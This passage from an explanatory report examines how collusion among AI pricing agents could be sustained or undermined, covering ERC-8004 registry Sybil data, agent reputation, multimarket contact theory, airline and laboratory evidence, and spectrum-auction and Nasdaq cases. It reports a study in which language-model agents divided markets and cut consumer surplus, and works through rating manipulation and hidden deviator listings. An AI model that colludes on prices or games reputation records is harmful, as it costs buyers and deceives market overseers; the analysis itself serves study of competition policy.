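| Can a rival follow it to other markets? | Usually only on the same blockchain | Within the platform, or wherever it reuses the address | Wherever services accept the identity |

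### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Their data start on 29 January for Ethereum and 3 February for BNB Smart Chain and Base. Much of the study concerns Sybil identities, where one party secretly runs many identifiers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
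| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers with signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

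The second row is a generous count of working agents because it includes any agent whose registration file was valid and named at least one service, even if the service did nothing useful. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no file. Nearly half of Ethereum's agents came from transactions that registered several agents at once. Almost 50,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same description of a trading agent.

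Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that, on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, about 95% of agents had no client on record and agents rarely rated one another.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing the funding of their wallets. A new wallet needs coins to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund it. The researchers traced each reviewer to the first wallet that had sent it coins, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers who led back to the same source. They also linked reviewers across blockchains when the same address had funded them.

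A common funder does not prove that wallets have the same owner, since customers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange wallet could also look related. The method can also miss Sybils, because it leaves out funders that are contracts. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions.

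Feedback patterns suggest large-scale coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all feedback there. Across the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of records cited neither a payment nor a task. During the period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no payments of the type x402 uses.

After Xiong and colleagues removed the suspect feedback, about 6,000 agents, or 3.5% of those registered, still had a rating. Among agents with both suspect and other feedback, the suspect feedback had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

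A cartel could exploit this weakness to punish a deviator. The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and reviewers can post almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with average m, one more rating can move the average to any target τ:

new rating = (n + 1)τ − nm

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000, without buying anything from the agent. On Base, submitting the rating would cost about a quarter of a cent.

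QuickNode's explorer blocks that attack by excluding values outside the range 0 to 100. If an agent had four ratings averaging 95, four zeros would still pull its average below 50, at a cost of about one cent on Base. The agent would then need 34 perfect ratings to bring its average back to 90, but its owner could submit those from other wallets for about 9 cents. Bad ratings are therefore a weak punishment for an owner willing to fake good ones. They would do more harm if buyers' agents acted on scores automatically. *AgentValve* (2026) criticises that practice because the registry does not limit a buyer's losses.

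### Whether software can have a reputation

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot govern agents built on language models, even when the records are accurate. For reputation to work, the party that holds it must persist, behave consistently and meet others repeatedly. Both the party and its community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe its conduct. A bad reputation must hurt its holder, a new identity must be hard to obtain, and bystanders must learn from seeing others punished. People roughly meet these conditions because they have bodies that last, can suffer and are hard to copy.

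An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory and tools, and its operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name. New instructions can make the same model behave very differently, and its behaviour can also drift during an ordinary conversation. Using the model does not change its parameters, so anything it seems to learn from a punishment is stored in a temporary context or an external memory, which the operator can erase. The operator can also replace a punished agent with an identical copy in seconds.

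Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this:

- An operator can keep a trusted name and put a different model behind it.
- An operator can discard a damaged name and start again.
- Someone can copy a trusted agent's behaviour, modify the copy and benefit from the resemblance.

An ERC-8004 identifier belongs to a wallet, so the owner can change the agent's software and keep the same identifier. Drake's hardware key would have the same limitation if it proved only which device an agent used.

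Even if an agent is wiped or replaced, its principal remains and bears the loss from punishment. When rivals punish the charger shop, its owner loses $1,000 a week. The owner can remember the punishment after wiping the agent's memory and can tell the next agent to keep the price at $20. The discount factor in the cartel's condition is also the owner's, so the agent itself does not have to fear punishment. Replacing the agent would not help the owner as long as rivals kept punishing the shop.

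Hu and colleagues reject sanctions on operators as a fallback, citing what they call "progressive principal erosion". Such sanctions depend on rivals being able to identify the principal or some asset that it cannot easily abandon. A marketplace seller with a brand, a warehouse and a business account has plenty to lose, but the owner of a new ERC-8004 wallet may have nothing else that rivals can find. Hu and colleagues accept that a large enough deposit could make fake identities uneconomical, but regard this as economic regulation, not reputation. A deposit would at least make an unknown principal bear a loss.

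Their point about unpredictable behaviour holds even when everyone knows the principal. The principal may intend to collude while a newly updated model undercuts the agreed price by mistake. A cartel of such agents would need punishments milder than grim trigger, or some way to distinguish an error from a deliberate price cut.

However, changes inside an agent may matter less to a cartel than to customers. A customer who entrusts an agent with a complicated booking needs it to be competent, and a new model could be worse at the job. The charger cartel mainly needs the price to stay at $20, which is a simple instruction to give, and compliance is easy to check if prices are public.

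### Who loses when names are weak

Honest sellers and loyal cartel members both want others to recognise them, while cheats and deviators prefer to hide. Weak identifiers in a public registry can still do less harm to a small cartel than to honest trade, because the cartel can manage without the registry. Its members can exchange wallet addresses privately, prove who they are by signing messages, and treat everyone else as a competitor. Someone who creates many fake identities still cannot produce a member's signature.

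A customer could also buy only from sellers it already knows, but would then lose the wider choice that a registry is meant to offer. Fake ratings do less damage to the cartel too, because even honest ratings rarely show who undercut whom. Cartel members could even use fake identities to list the same charger under several names, all at $20, so that customers believe many independent shops charge that price.

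Free identifiers make it easier for a cartel member to cheat. A charger shop could keep its known listing at $20 and open another at $19.90 under a new identifier. The other shops would see the lower price but might think it came from a new competitor.

The earlier condition for collusion can include this possibility. Let s be the share of customers that the second listing attracts, with the remaining customers still divided equally among the n known shops. The cheating shop's extra profit in that period is s(n − 1)/n × Π, where Π is the cartel's total profit. As before, rivals trace the listing to the shop with probability q and then end its profits permanently. The shop prefers to comply when

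q × δ/(1 − δ) × Π/n ≥ s(n − 1)/n × Π

which simplifies to

δ ≥ s(n − 1) / (s(n − 1) + q)

If every customer moves to the cheaper listing, s = 1 and the condition is the same as in the first section. With three shops and a tracing probability of 0.2, the minimum δ is then 0.91. It falls to 0.50 if only a tenth of customers trust the unknown listing enough to buy from it.

Reliable reputations can therefore help a cartel even if they contain no information about prices. They give customers a reason to prefer established shops, which makes a member's hidden second listing less profitable and also protects the cartel from genuine entrants. If ratings are easy to fake, however, a deviator can make its new listing look established. Weak identity then harms customers, who cannot tell whether the listing is trustworthy, as well as the cartel, which cannot tell who owns it.

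A deviator must also hide the source of its money. If the second listing's wallet got its first coins from the shop's main wallet, rivals could link the two with the method Xiong and colleagues used on reviewers. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the protocol group reviewers by funding source or verified identity and limit each group's influence. A registry that published similar groups for sellers would raise q for a cartel and help customers avoid repeat offenders. A deviator could respond by funding the second wallet from an unrelated source, and one careful shop would be much harder to catch than 80 reviewer wallets that all behave the same way.

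Free names harm large cartels the most. If one of three charger shops secretly cuts its price, the others can match the cut without knowing who made it. But a cartel of 1,000 delivery agents depends on a shared record of each agent's behavior, and an agent that breaks the agreement can escape its record by taking a new name for less than the price of one delivery.

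## How contact across several markets strengthens punishment

Multimarket contact means the same rivals meet in more than one market. For example, two delivery agents might bid against each other in both Leeds and York. If one undercuts the other in York, its rival can retaliate in Leeds as well, so the agent that undercuts has more to lose.

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) sets out the conditions under which contact across several markets helps firms collude. It does not always help, because a firm that expects punishment in every market would do better to cheat in all of them at once, and collect every short-term gain before the punishment starts, than to cheat in only one. The cartel therefore holds if, for each firm, the total value of complying in all its markets is at least the total gain from undercutting in all of them. Economists call this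 pooling the constraints.

### When pooling adds nothing

Take n identical firms that meet in m identical markets, each worth Π per period at the collusive price, with the same constant unit cost everywhere. A firm complies when

m × Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ m × Π

The m cancels, which leaves the single-market condition, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Ten markets make both the loss from punishment and the gain from cheating ten times as large. Thomas (1998) notes in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, a US Federal Trade Commission paper, that Bernheim and Whinston call this an "irrelevance result".

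Pooling helps when the threat of punishment is stronger than collusion requires in one market and too weak in another. Neubauer (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Collusion and the Internal Structure of Firms*, calls the surplus "slack enforcement power" that firms can move between markets. Such a difference can arise when firms meet more often in one market than in the other. Thomas gives an example with two sellers in each market, where collusion requires δ ≥ 0.5 in a market that trades every period and δ ≥ 0.707 in one that trades every second period. If the two markets have the same total value over time and are pooled, collusion in both requires δ ≥ 0.618.

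Linking markets can also help when each firm has lower costs in a different one. Each firm can hold back where its costs are higher in return for the other doing the same, and the firms end up with separate spheres of influence. Even identical markets can be worth linking if a firm fears losing both more than twice as much as it fears losing one. Neubauer attributes this point to the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo. A shop would have this fear if it had a loan that it could repay from either market alone.

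### Two couriers and a local rival

Couriers A and B are the only sellers in Leeds and share its business equally. In York they also face a local courier that works nowhere else. Each city is worth 1 per period at the collusive price. With two sellers, collusion in Leeds needs δ ≥ 0.5. York has three sellers, so collusion there needs δ ≥ 0.667 on its own.

Pooling does not change the local courier's position, because nobody can punish it in Leeds. It complies only if its share of York is at least 1 − δ. A and B can give it exactly that much and split the remaining δ between them. Each then earns 1/2 in Leeds and δ/2 in York, and complies when

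(1/2 + δ/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. At δ = 0.62, the local courier gets 38% of York, and A and B get 31% each:

| At δ = 0.62 | Value of complying | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Local courier, York | 1.00 | 1 |
| A or B, Leeds only | 1.32 | 1 |
| A or B, York only | 0.82 | 1 |
| A or B, both cities | 2.13 | 2 |

A and B would each cheat in York if it were their only market, but their surplus in Leeds more than covers the shortfall in York. Without pooling, each of the three couriers would need 38% of York, which is impossible because the shares would total 114%.

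Customers in York thus pay the collusive price because of what A and B have at stake in Leeds. The local courier gets a larger share of York than either of the bigger firms, since they have to give it enough business to keep it from undercutting that price.

### What a common identifier adds

This assumes that B recognises A in both cities. If the agents use unrelated pseudonyms, B may not realise that the agent undercutting it in York is also its competitor in Leeds. A price war would follow in York, but Leeds would stay at the collusive price.

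At δ = 0.62, A gains 0.69 by undercutting in York alone, and the price war there costs it only 0.51 in later profits. The risk of also losing Leeds, worth another 0.82, deters A even if B has only a 23% chance of recognizing it there as the agent that undercut in York. A common identifier would raise that chance to nearly 100%, but the cartel may not need one if B can already make a decent guess from wallet payments or writing style.

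An identifier can also carry news. B needs none in the example so far, because it works in York and sees the undercut itself. Now change the example so that B works only in Leeds and York has two local couriers. A is the only firm in both cities. Each local courier still needs a share of 1 − δ, which leaves A with 2δ − 1 of York. If B would punish A in Leeds for an undercut in York, A complies when

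(1/2 + 2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which gives δ ≥ 0.625. That is still below 0.667, even though no two couriers meet in more than one city. A shared record of deviations could therefore give a cartel much of the benefit of multimarket contact without the contact. B's motive is the weak point, since it would give up its own profits in Leeds over an undercut that did it no harm. The cartel would need a rule like the one in Milgrom and colleagues' model, where a trader that spares an offender becomes an offender too.

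News of undercutting is more useful the sooner it arrives. In the first version, A and B both work in both cities. If York's customers hire couriers in the morning and Leeds's in the afternoon, B can respond to undercutting in York by competing in Leeds the same day, so A can no longer profit from cheating in both. A's best way to cheat is then to comply in the morning and undercut in the afternoon, and the minimum δ falls from 0.6 to 0.41. At that level of patience, A and B would have to leave 59% of York to the local courier.

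The threat also depends on who makes the decisions. Neubauer points out that large firms often give each market to a separate manager responsible for one division's profit. If those managers do not coordinate, a manager in York has no reason to care about retaliation in Leeds, and pooling fails. The same would be true if a principal ran one agent per city and told each to maximise its own city's profit. Neubauer finds an exception when serving both markets lowers a firm's costs, since independent managers can then collude more easily than a head office can. But a principal that wants its agents to consider profits in both cities can tell them to, or use one agent for both.

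Linking markets carries a risk for the cartel when firms cannot reliably detect cheating. Thomas describes two markets that each have a one-in-four chance of a slump that firms cannot tell apart from a secret price cut. If a slump ends collusion only in the market where it occurs, the probability that collusion survives in both markets is 9/16, in one 6/16 and in neither 1/16. If a slump in either market ends collusion in both, the chance of losing both rises to 7/16.

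Thomas finds that saving the harshest punishment for when both markets look bad can also fail. If firms observe everything in one market, no false alarm occurs there, and a firm that cheats only in the other market never triggers the harshest punishment. The well-observed market then does not help deter cheating in the poorly observed one. A registry that identified an agent in every market but left its rivals unsure what it had done could spread mistaken price wars from one market to another.

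### Airlines, telephones and hummus

Airlines fly under their own names, so studies of them show how contact across markets affects competition when rivals can always recognise one another. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2023), in *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, report that most field studies find weaker competition where firms meet in more markets. Their examples include a 1994 study of US airlines by Evans and Kessides and a 1997 study of mobile telephony by Parker and Röller. The telephony study examined markets with two operators and also considered cross-ownership, where companies hold stakes in one another's businesses, because this can soften competition even between firms that meet in only one market.

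The meaning of the 1994 airline result is disputed. *Multimarket Contact, Merger, and Airline Collusion* (Yan, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, describes Evans and Kessides as explaining fares without finding significant evidence of collusion. Both accounts could be right, since multimarket contact can accompany higher fares for reasons other than collusion.

*Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Ciliberto and Williams, 2014) tries to measure collusion directly, using a model of airline demand and pricing in which the degree of cooperation between two carriers depends on how many markets they share. Carriers with little contact did not cooperate on fares, while those that shared many markets came close to perfect coordination. Extra contact mattered only when existing contact was low or moderate. According to Yan's summary, more contact between two of the older network airlines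 left fares almost unchanged, but the same increase between one of them and a low-cost carrier raised them a great deal.

Yan's own study uses a 10% sample of US domestic tickets from 1993 to mid-2023 and covers the 20 largest airlines. It compares the average fares of each pair of airlines on each route they share, in nearly 3.9 million observations. For every 1,000 additional city pairs that two airlines both serve, the gap between their fares is $4.69 smaller, about 11% of the average gap of $43. Their fares also vary less over time, by about 1% of the average variation.

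A smaller gap between fares is an indirect sign of collusion. Yan reasons that airlines offer different services and would normally charge different fares, so close fares suggest coordination. But fierce competition can also push two sellers to nearly the same price. The result also does not show whether passengers paid more.

If contact softens competition, reducing contact should restore some of it. In Yan's regression, gains and losses of contact have equal and opposite effects, so the predicted fare gap widens by $4.69 if two airlines stop meeting on 1,000 city pairs. This prediction is a weak guide to what happens when an airline withdraws from a route, because airlines often leave when demand is poor, and poor demand also affects fares. Ciliberto and Williams's results suggest that small cuts in contact would achieve little among the largest carriers. American and Delta shared 5,677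 one-way city pairs in the second quarter of 2023, and they would have to give up a great many before changes in contact made a difference.

Firms choose where to compete, which complicates all such estimates. Large airlines are drawn to the same profitable routes, so contact and high fares can appear together even if neither causes the other. Yan's comparisons account for lasting differences between routes and between pairs of airlines, but not fully for changes that affect contact and fares at the same time, such as a growing city that attracts new flights and supports higher fares.

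Contact may be part of a firm's strategy. Ghemawat and Thomas, in *Strategic Interaction across Countries and Multinational Agglomeration*, test whether rivalry across borders helps explain why the largest cement companies have increasingly entered the same countries since the 1980s. If firms seek contact where they expect it to support high prices, a simple comparison will exaggerate the effect of contact. It can also understate the effect. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, show that firms can collude by staying out of each other's territories, in which case successful colluders would have very little contact.

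*The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact* (Arie, Markovich and Varela, 2012) argues that ordinary competition can produce the same link between contact and prices without collusion, and presents evidence from US airlines. For instance, an airline can move a plane between routes, so a rival's arrival on one route can affect how many seats the airline offers on another. In the paper's model, a change in contact can alter the quantity a firm supplies in a market by up to 50%.

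Eizenberg and colleagues study packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two firms lead both markets. Instead of relying on past changes in contact, they estimate demand and costs, then calculate the highest prices the firms could sustain with and without linking the two products. Linking them could raise prices and profits by less than one percentage point. Unlike the airline estimates, this figure is an upper limit on what the two firms could gain. The gain is small partly because smaller competitors limit what the leaders can charge. It is also small because the two leaders do not each have a clear advantage in a different product, so neither has much to offer the other in exchange for restraint.

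### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the problem of firms choosing their own markets by assigning contact at random. In *Multigame contact and cooperation*, Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) had 436 students play two prisoner's dilemmas side by side, some with the same partner in both games and others with a different partner in each.

In both games, two cooperators earned 135 points each and two defectors earned 60 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 216 in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one, while the cooperator got 45. After three guaranteed rounds, a computer decided at random whether each match continued, and the probability of continuing serves as δ. With different partners, cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.52 in the hard game and δ ≥ 0.11 in the easy one. With a single partner, pooling makes cooperation possible in both games when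 δ ≥ 0.38. At δ = 0.5, only students with a single partner should have been able to sustain cooperation in the hard game.

Montez and colleagues found that having a single partner for both games made no significant difference to cooperation at continuation probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The test at 0.5 may have been weak, because the hard game needs only 0.52 by itself, which leaves little room for a single partner to help. To gather more evidence on whether players link the two games, they ran a second experiment in which a single partner had a much larger theoretical advantage. In each round, 128 new students learned the result of the hard game before playing the easy one. A defector in the hard game could therefore be punished within the same round, which lowered the pooled threshold to 0.06.

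Students with a single partner did cooperate more in the hard game this time. Overall cooperation, however, was 60% with one partner and 57% with two, a difference that chance could explain. What changed clearly was the pattern of outcomes:

| Mutual cooperation at δ = 0.5 | One partner | Two partners | One partner, hard game first | Two partners, hard game first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
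| In one game only | 18% | 33% | 10% | 37% |
| In neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Having the same partner in both games made students more likely to cooperate in both or in neither, and less likely to cooperate in only one. Their reactions to defection help to explain why. In the first experiment at δ = 0.5, Montez and colleagues looked at students who had cooperated in both games and then met a defection in one. Of those with a single partner, 25% retaliated in both games, compared with 15% of those with two partners. But 30% did not retaliate at all, compared with 17% of those with two partners. The theory relies on a threat that players rarely have to carry out. In this experiment, many students defected despite the threat, and some of their partners then stopped cooperating in both games.

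The published version, *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same conclusion. A follow-up, *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2025), was even less favourable to the theory. Students played a prisoner's dilemma alongside a stag hunt, in which both players do best by taking the same risk together but either can play safe. Having the same partner in both games could reduce success in both, and it lowered earnings. Many students punished a defection only in the game where it had happened, which was too mild to prevent defections. The occasional punishment across games still did damage.

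Earlier experiments produced mixed results. Montez and colleagues cite several that lend some support to the theory, one by Güth and colleagues that found no effect, and one by Yang and colleagues in which contact reduced cooperation. Yang and colleagues compared people playing one game with people playing two, so the extra complexity may have caused the difference.

The experiments suggest that contact across markets doesn't help sustain collusion when players punish inconsistently. But students are an imperfect guide to how AI agents would behave, because a principal could instruct its agent to respond to every deviation in every shared market. That would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also remove the forgiveness that kept some of the students' partnerships going after a mistake.

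### Language models that divide markets

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents that met in two markets at once. Two copies of the same language model each decided how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. In the main setting, one agent could make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. The agents had to maximise long-run profit over 50 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. They could not talk to each other, but they saw recent market data and could leave notes for themselves. The experiment covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all since replaced by newer ones.

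Many of the models divided the markets. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up as the only seller of the good it made more cheaply. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods were worth to buyers and what they paid, was about 73% of what it would have been under competition. Agents never returned to a market they had left. Only a few models also restricted output enough to hurt buyers, since an agent that is the only seller in a market can still produce a lot.

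The agents had strong incentives to divide the markets. Under Lin and colleagues' costs and demand, each agent would earn about 1,444 a round under competition and 1,800 under a perfect division. That division would leave buyers with 67% of the competitive surplus, so the typical run came close to it. An agent that re-entered its rival's market could gain at most 200 in the first round. If competition then returned for good, the agent would lose about 356 in every later round, so staying out is more profitable whenever the discount factor δ is at least 0.36.

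That calculation depends on the same rivals meeting in several markets. An agent that faced a different rival for each good would get nothing in return for leaving a market. Lin and colleagues infer that their agents stayed out because they understood that re-entry would provoke retaliation.

A simpler explanation is that each model followed a rule of thumb and specialised in whatever it made most cheaply. But the agents also split the markets when their costs were 49 and 50, so specialising saved very little. Even so, a difference of one could have been enough for each agent to choose a good, and two copies of the same model may well settle on the same plan. Lin and colleagues did not run a version in which each agent met different rivals in the two markets, as Montez and colleagues did with students. If agents in that version still abandoned their more expensive good, fear of retaliation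 across markets could not be the reason.

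## What happened when human markets hid or revealed names

To punish a trader for breaking from collusion, rivals need to know what happened and who did it. Regulators have sometimes changed how much traders could see of one of these while leaving the other mostly unchanged, which gives a rough idea of how much names contribute to collusion.

| Market | What changed | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
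| Nasdaq shares, 1997 | Dealers' orders on anonymous venues began to count towards the official best price | Hidden if the dealer wished | Prices still public |
| US spectrum auctions, 2008 | The regulator stopped naming bidders during the auction | Hidden | Highest bid on each licence still public |
| Interest-rate swaps, 2020 | Platforms stopped telling the two sides of an anonymous trade each other's names | Hidden | Prices still visible |
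| Danish concrete, 1993 | The competition authority began to publish the prices each firm actually charged | Already known | Newly public |

### Punishment by bidding

Since 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences to use the airwaves. In each round, companies can bid on any of the licences, and the auction ends when a round passes without a new bid. Most licences cover one band of frequencies in one local area, so the same companies may compete for dozens of licences at once. In the early auctions, the FCC published every bid after each round, with the bidder's name.

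*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. In it, 153 bidders competed for 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Bids were in whole dollars, so a bidder could put a market number in the last three digits of a bid at almost no cost.

US West and McLeod both wanted the licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod had held the highest bid on Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000 for 35 rounds when US West bid $313,378 there. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was about Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, which was $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and bid on Rochester again. US West then bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's licences and, in the same round, placed the bid that won Rochester.

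Other bidders put pressure on rivals without using codes. NorthCoast and NextWave had been outbidding each other for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for more than 100 rounds. NextWave had to raise its bid by $256,000 to recover Harrisburg, and it let NorthCoast have Canton.

NorthCoast knew where to retaliate because it knew who had outbid it. If any of ten rivals could have made the bid in Canton and NorthCoast had punished one at random, the culprit's expected loss would have fallen from $256,000 to $25,600, and nine times out of ten NorthCoast would have punished an innocent bidder.

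Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of punishment, 23 of them with codes. In 19 bouts the punisher won the licence it wanted within five rounds. Only six bidders used these methods regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered.

The six also paid less for the two licences in each market that were open to every bidder, an average of $2.52 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for the others. Part of the gap comes from Sprint, which did not punish anyone and paid $6.16. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimate $3.06 for the six and $4.41 for the rest, a discount of 31%. (They report 36% because they divide the gap by the average of the two prices.) The third licence in each market was reserved for small firms and drew more competition. For those licences, the six paid about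 the same as the others before adjustment and 16% less after it.

Whether punishment caused the discount is less clear. Where a bidder won a licence after punishing a rival, the price was hardly lower than predicted from the market's characteristics. In total, those licences sold for $12 million to $18 million less than predicted, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. The punishing bids added about $5.5 million to the prices of other licences.

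Cramton and Schwartz argue that these figures miss most of the effect. Bidders punish only when a rival is already driving up the price, so the licences involved are unusually contested. The threat may do more to lower prices on licences where nobody has to carry it out. That fits the theory of repeated games, but it is hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that the six were better at finding cheap licences.

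### From hidden codes to hidden names

The FCC first dealt with the codes by making bidders choose from a menu of amounts, so they could no longer write messages in the final digits of their bids. Bidders' names were still public, and bidders continued to punish rivals.

Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe an example from the 2006 AWS-1 auction. Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii. T-Mobile responded by bidding in Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led for 55 rounds. It was T-Mobile's only bid there. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

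The FCC had decided to hide bidders' names in AWS-1 only if competition looked weak. It measured competition by dividing the total amount of spectrum that bidders were entitled to bid for by the amount on sale. The ratio was 3.04, just above the cut-off of 3, so the names stayed public. In the 700 MHz auction of 2008, the FCC withheld names until the end. It also withheld losing bids and information about how much each bidder could still buy.

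Bajari and Yeo looked for retaliation in both auctions. Under their loosest definition, a bidder retaliates if it has just lost the lead on one licence to a rival and then bids on another that the rival had clearly shown interest in and it had not. The strictest definition also requires that the target be unambiguous, and that the bidder keep retaliating while the rival persists and stop when the rival stops.

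| | AWS-1 (names shown) | 700 MHz (names hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Total bids | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Bouts of retaliation, loosest definition | 317 | 275 |
| Bouts of retaliation, strictest definition | 38 | 17 |
| Strictest definition, per 10,000 bids | 23 | 5 |

Many of the 17 bouts in the auction without names are probably coincidences that look like retaliation, since a bidder could not see whom to punish. Some bidders may have guessed correctly, though, because a regional phone company's home markets are publicly known. If coincidences were equally common per bid in AWS-1, they would account for about 8 of its 38 bouts, leaving about 30.

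Bajari and Yeo do not treat the comparison as conclusive. The two auctions had different bidders, licences and minimum bids. On most licences the FCC also cut the number of bid amounts bidders could choose from, from nine to one, which by itself limited what they could signal. The average price per unit of spectrum rose from $0.54 to $1.28, but this does not settle the question either, because 700 MHz signals travel farther and pass through walls more easily, which made those licences worth more.

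Fear of retaliation can affect bidding even when no one retaliates. In later work on an FCC auction, Fox and Bajari explain that a bidder may decide not to pursue another licence because it fears retaliatory bids on licences where it is already the high bidder. They consider the concern about such intimidation well founded. A count of retaliatory bids would miss bidders deterred in this way.

Some bidders objected to anonymous bidding. MetroPCS argued that small companies needed to see who else was bidding so they could reassure their lenders about what a licence was worth. Peter Cramton, on behalf of AT&T, one of the six regular punishers in the 1996–97 auction, argued that hiding names would make the allocation of licences less efficient.

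Bidders can also hold back without knowing any names. Cramton and Schwartz describe an auction of two identical items to two bidders, with a single price that rises from zero until the bidders want no more than two items in total. Each bidder values both items equally, at an amount V that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that only the bidder knows. If one bidder cuts its demand to one item, the other does best to do the same, and the auction ends at once. Each then gets an item worth V for nothing. A bidder that fights for both items has to wait until the price reaches the other's value, and its average profit is

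V²/100

For any V below 100, a bidder makes less on average by fighting than by settling. For example, a bidder with a value of 60 makes 60 by settling and 36 on average by fighting. Both bidders therefore settle, and the seller earns nothing. Each needs to see only how many items the other still wants, so hiding names would not prevent this. Bajari and Yeo point out that cutting demand in this way requires no coordination, so it may not count as collusion.

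### The missing odd eighths on Nasdaq

Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The difference, called the spread, is what a customer loses by buying and immediately selling. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. The spread on those stocks was therefore at least 25 cents. A customer who bought and immediately sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread had been one eighth.

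Every quote on Nasdaq's main screen carried the dealer's name. *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency* (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003) summarises the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings that dealers harassed anyone who narrowed a spread, refused to trade with them, or narrowed the spread on a stock in which the offender was a leading dealer. The last response punished the offender in another market, like the response to the undercutting courier in the earlier Leeds and York example.

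Before 1997, dealers could offer better prices anonymously on private trading venues such as Instinet, but they gained little by it because those prices did not count towards the official best price, which brokers had to give their customers. New rules made them count from January 1997, so a dealer could set the best price in the market, and win business with it, without revealing its name.

Simaan and colleagues examined quotes for 87 stocks over ten trading days in September 1997. By then, prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, so if dealers had used every price equally often, about half of all quotes would have been on odd sixteenths.

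| Share of time on odd sixteenths | Named quotes | Anonymous venues that dealers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All quotes | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Quotes at the best price | 11.5% | 36.2% |
| Quotes alone at the best price | 11.7% | 49.1% |

The best price was available only on anonymous venues 19% of the time. Dealers had to pay to place orders on these venues, while quoting under their own names was free, so they evidently valued anonymity. One possible reason is that they feared retaliation.

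Dealers also had other reasons to hide their names. A dealer that has just bought a large block of shares wants to sell it quickly, and the price may drop if others learn who is selling. Such a dealer would offer a good price anonymously even if there were no punishment to fear. Odd sixteenths became more common towards the end of the day on the anonymous venues that dealers preferred, which fits this explanation because dealers try to clear their holdings then. But odd sixteenths also became more common among named quotes, though they remained rare there.

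The study has weaknesses. Simaan and colleagues could not see who had placed each order, so they inferred it from the venue. Some anonymous orders may have been priced in steps finer than a sixteenth, and rounding them for the public feed could have put many on odd sixteenths by accident. A traders' association funded Simaan's research, and Whitcomb chaired the trading firm that supplied the data. Even so, rounding and the need to sell quickly do not easily explain why named dealers used so few odd sixteenths when they alone set the best price.

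Since December 2002, dealers have also been able to post anonymous quotes on Nasdaq itself. Benhami (2006), in *Liquidity providers' valuation of anonymity*, finds that these quotes were alone at the best price only 8% of the time. Dealers reached that position by improving on the best price more actively than they did with regular quotes. This effect is in the same direction as the one in the earlier study.

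### Names after an anonymous trade

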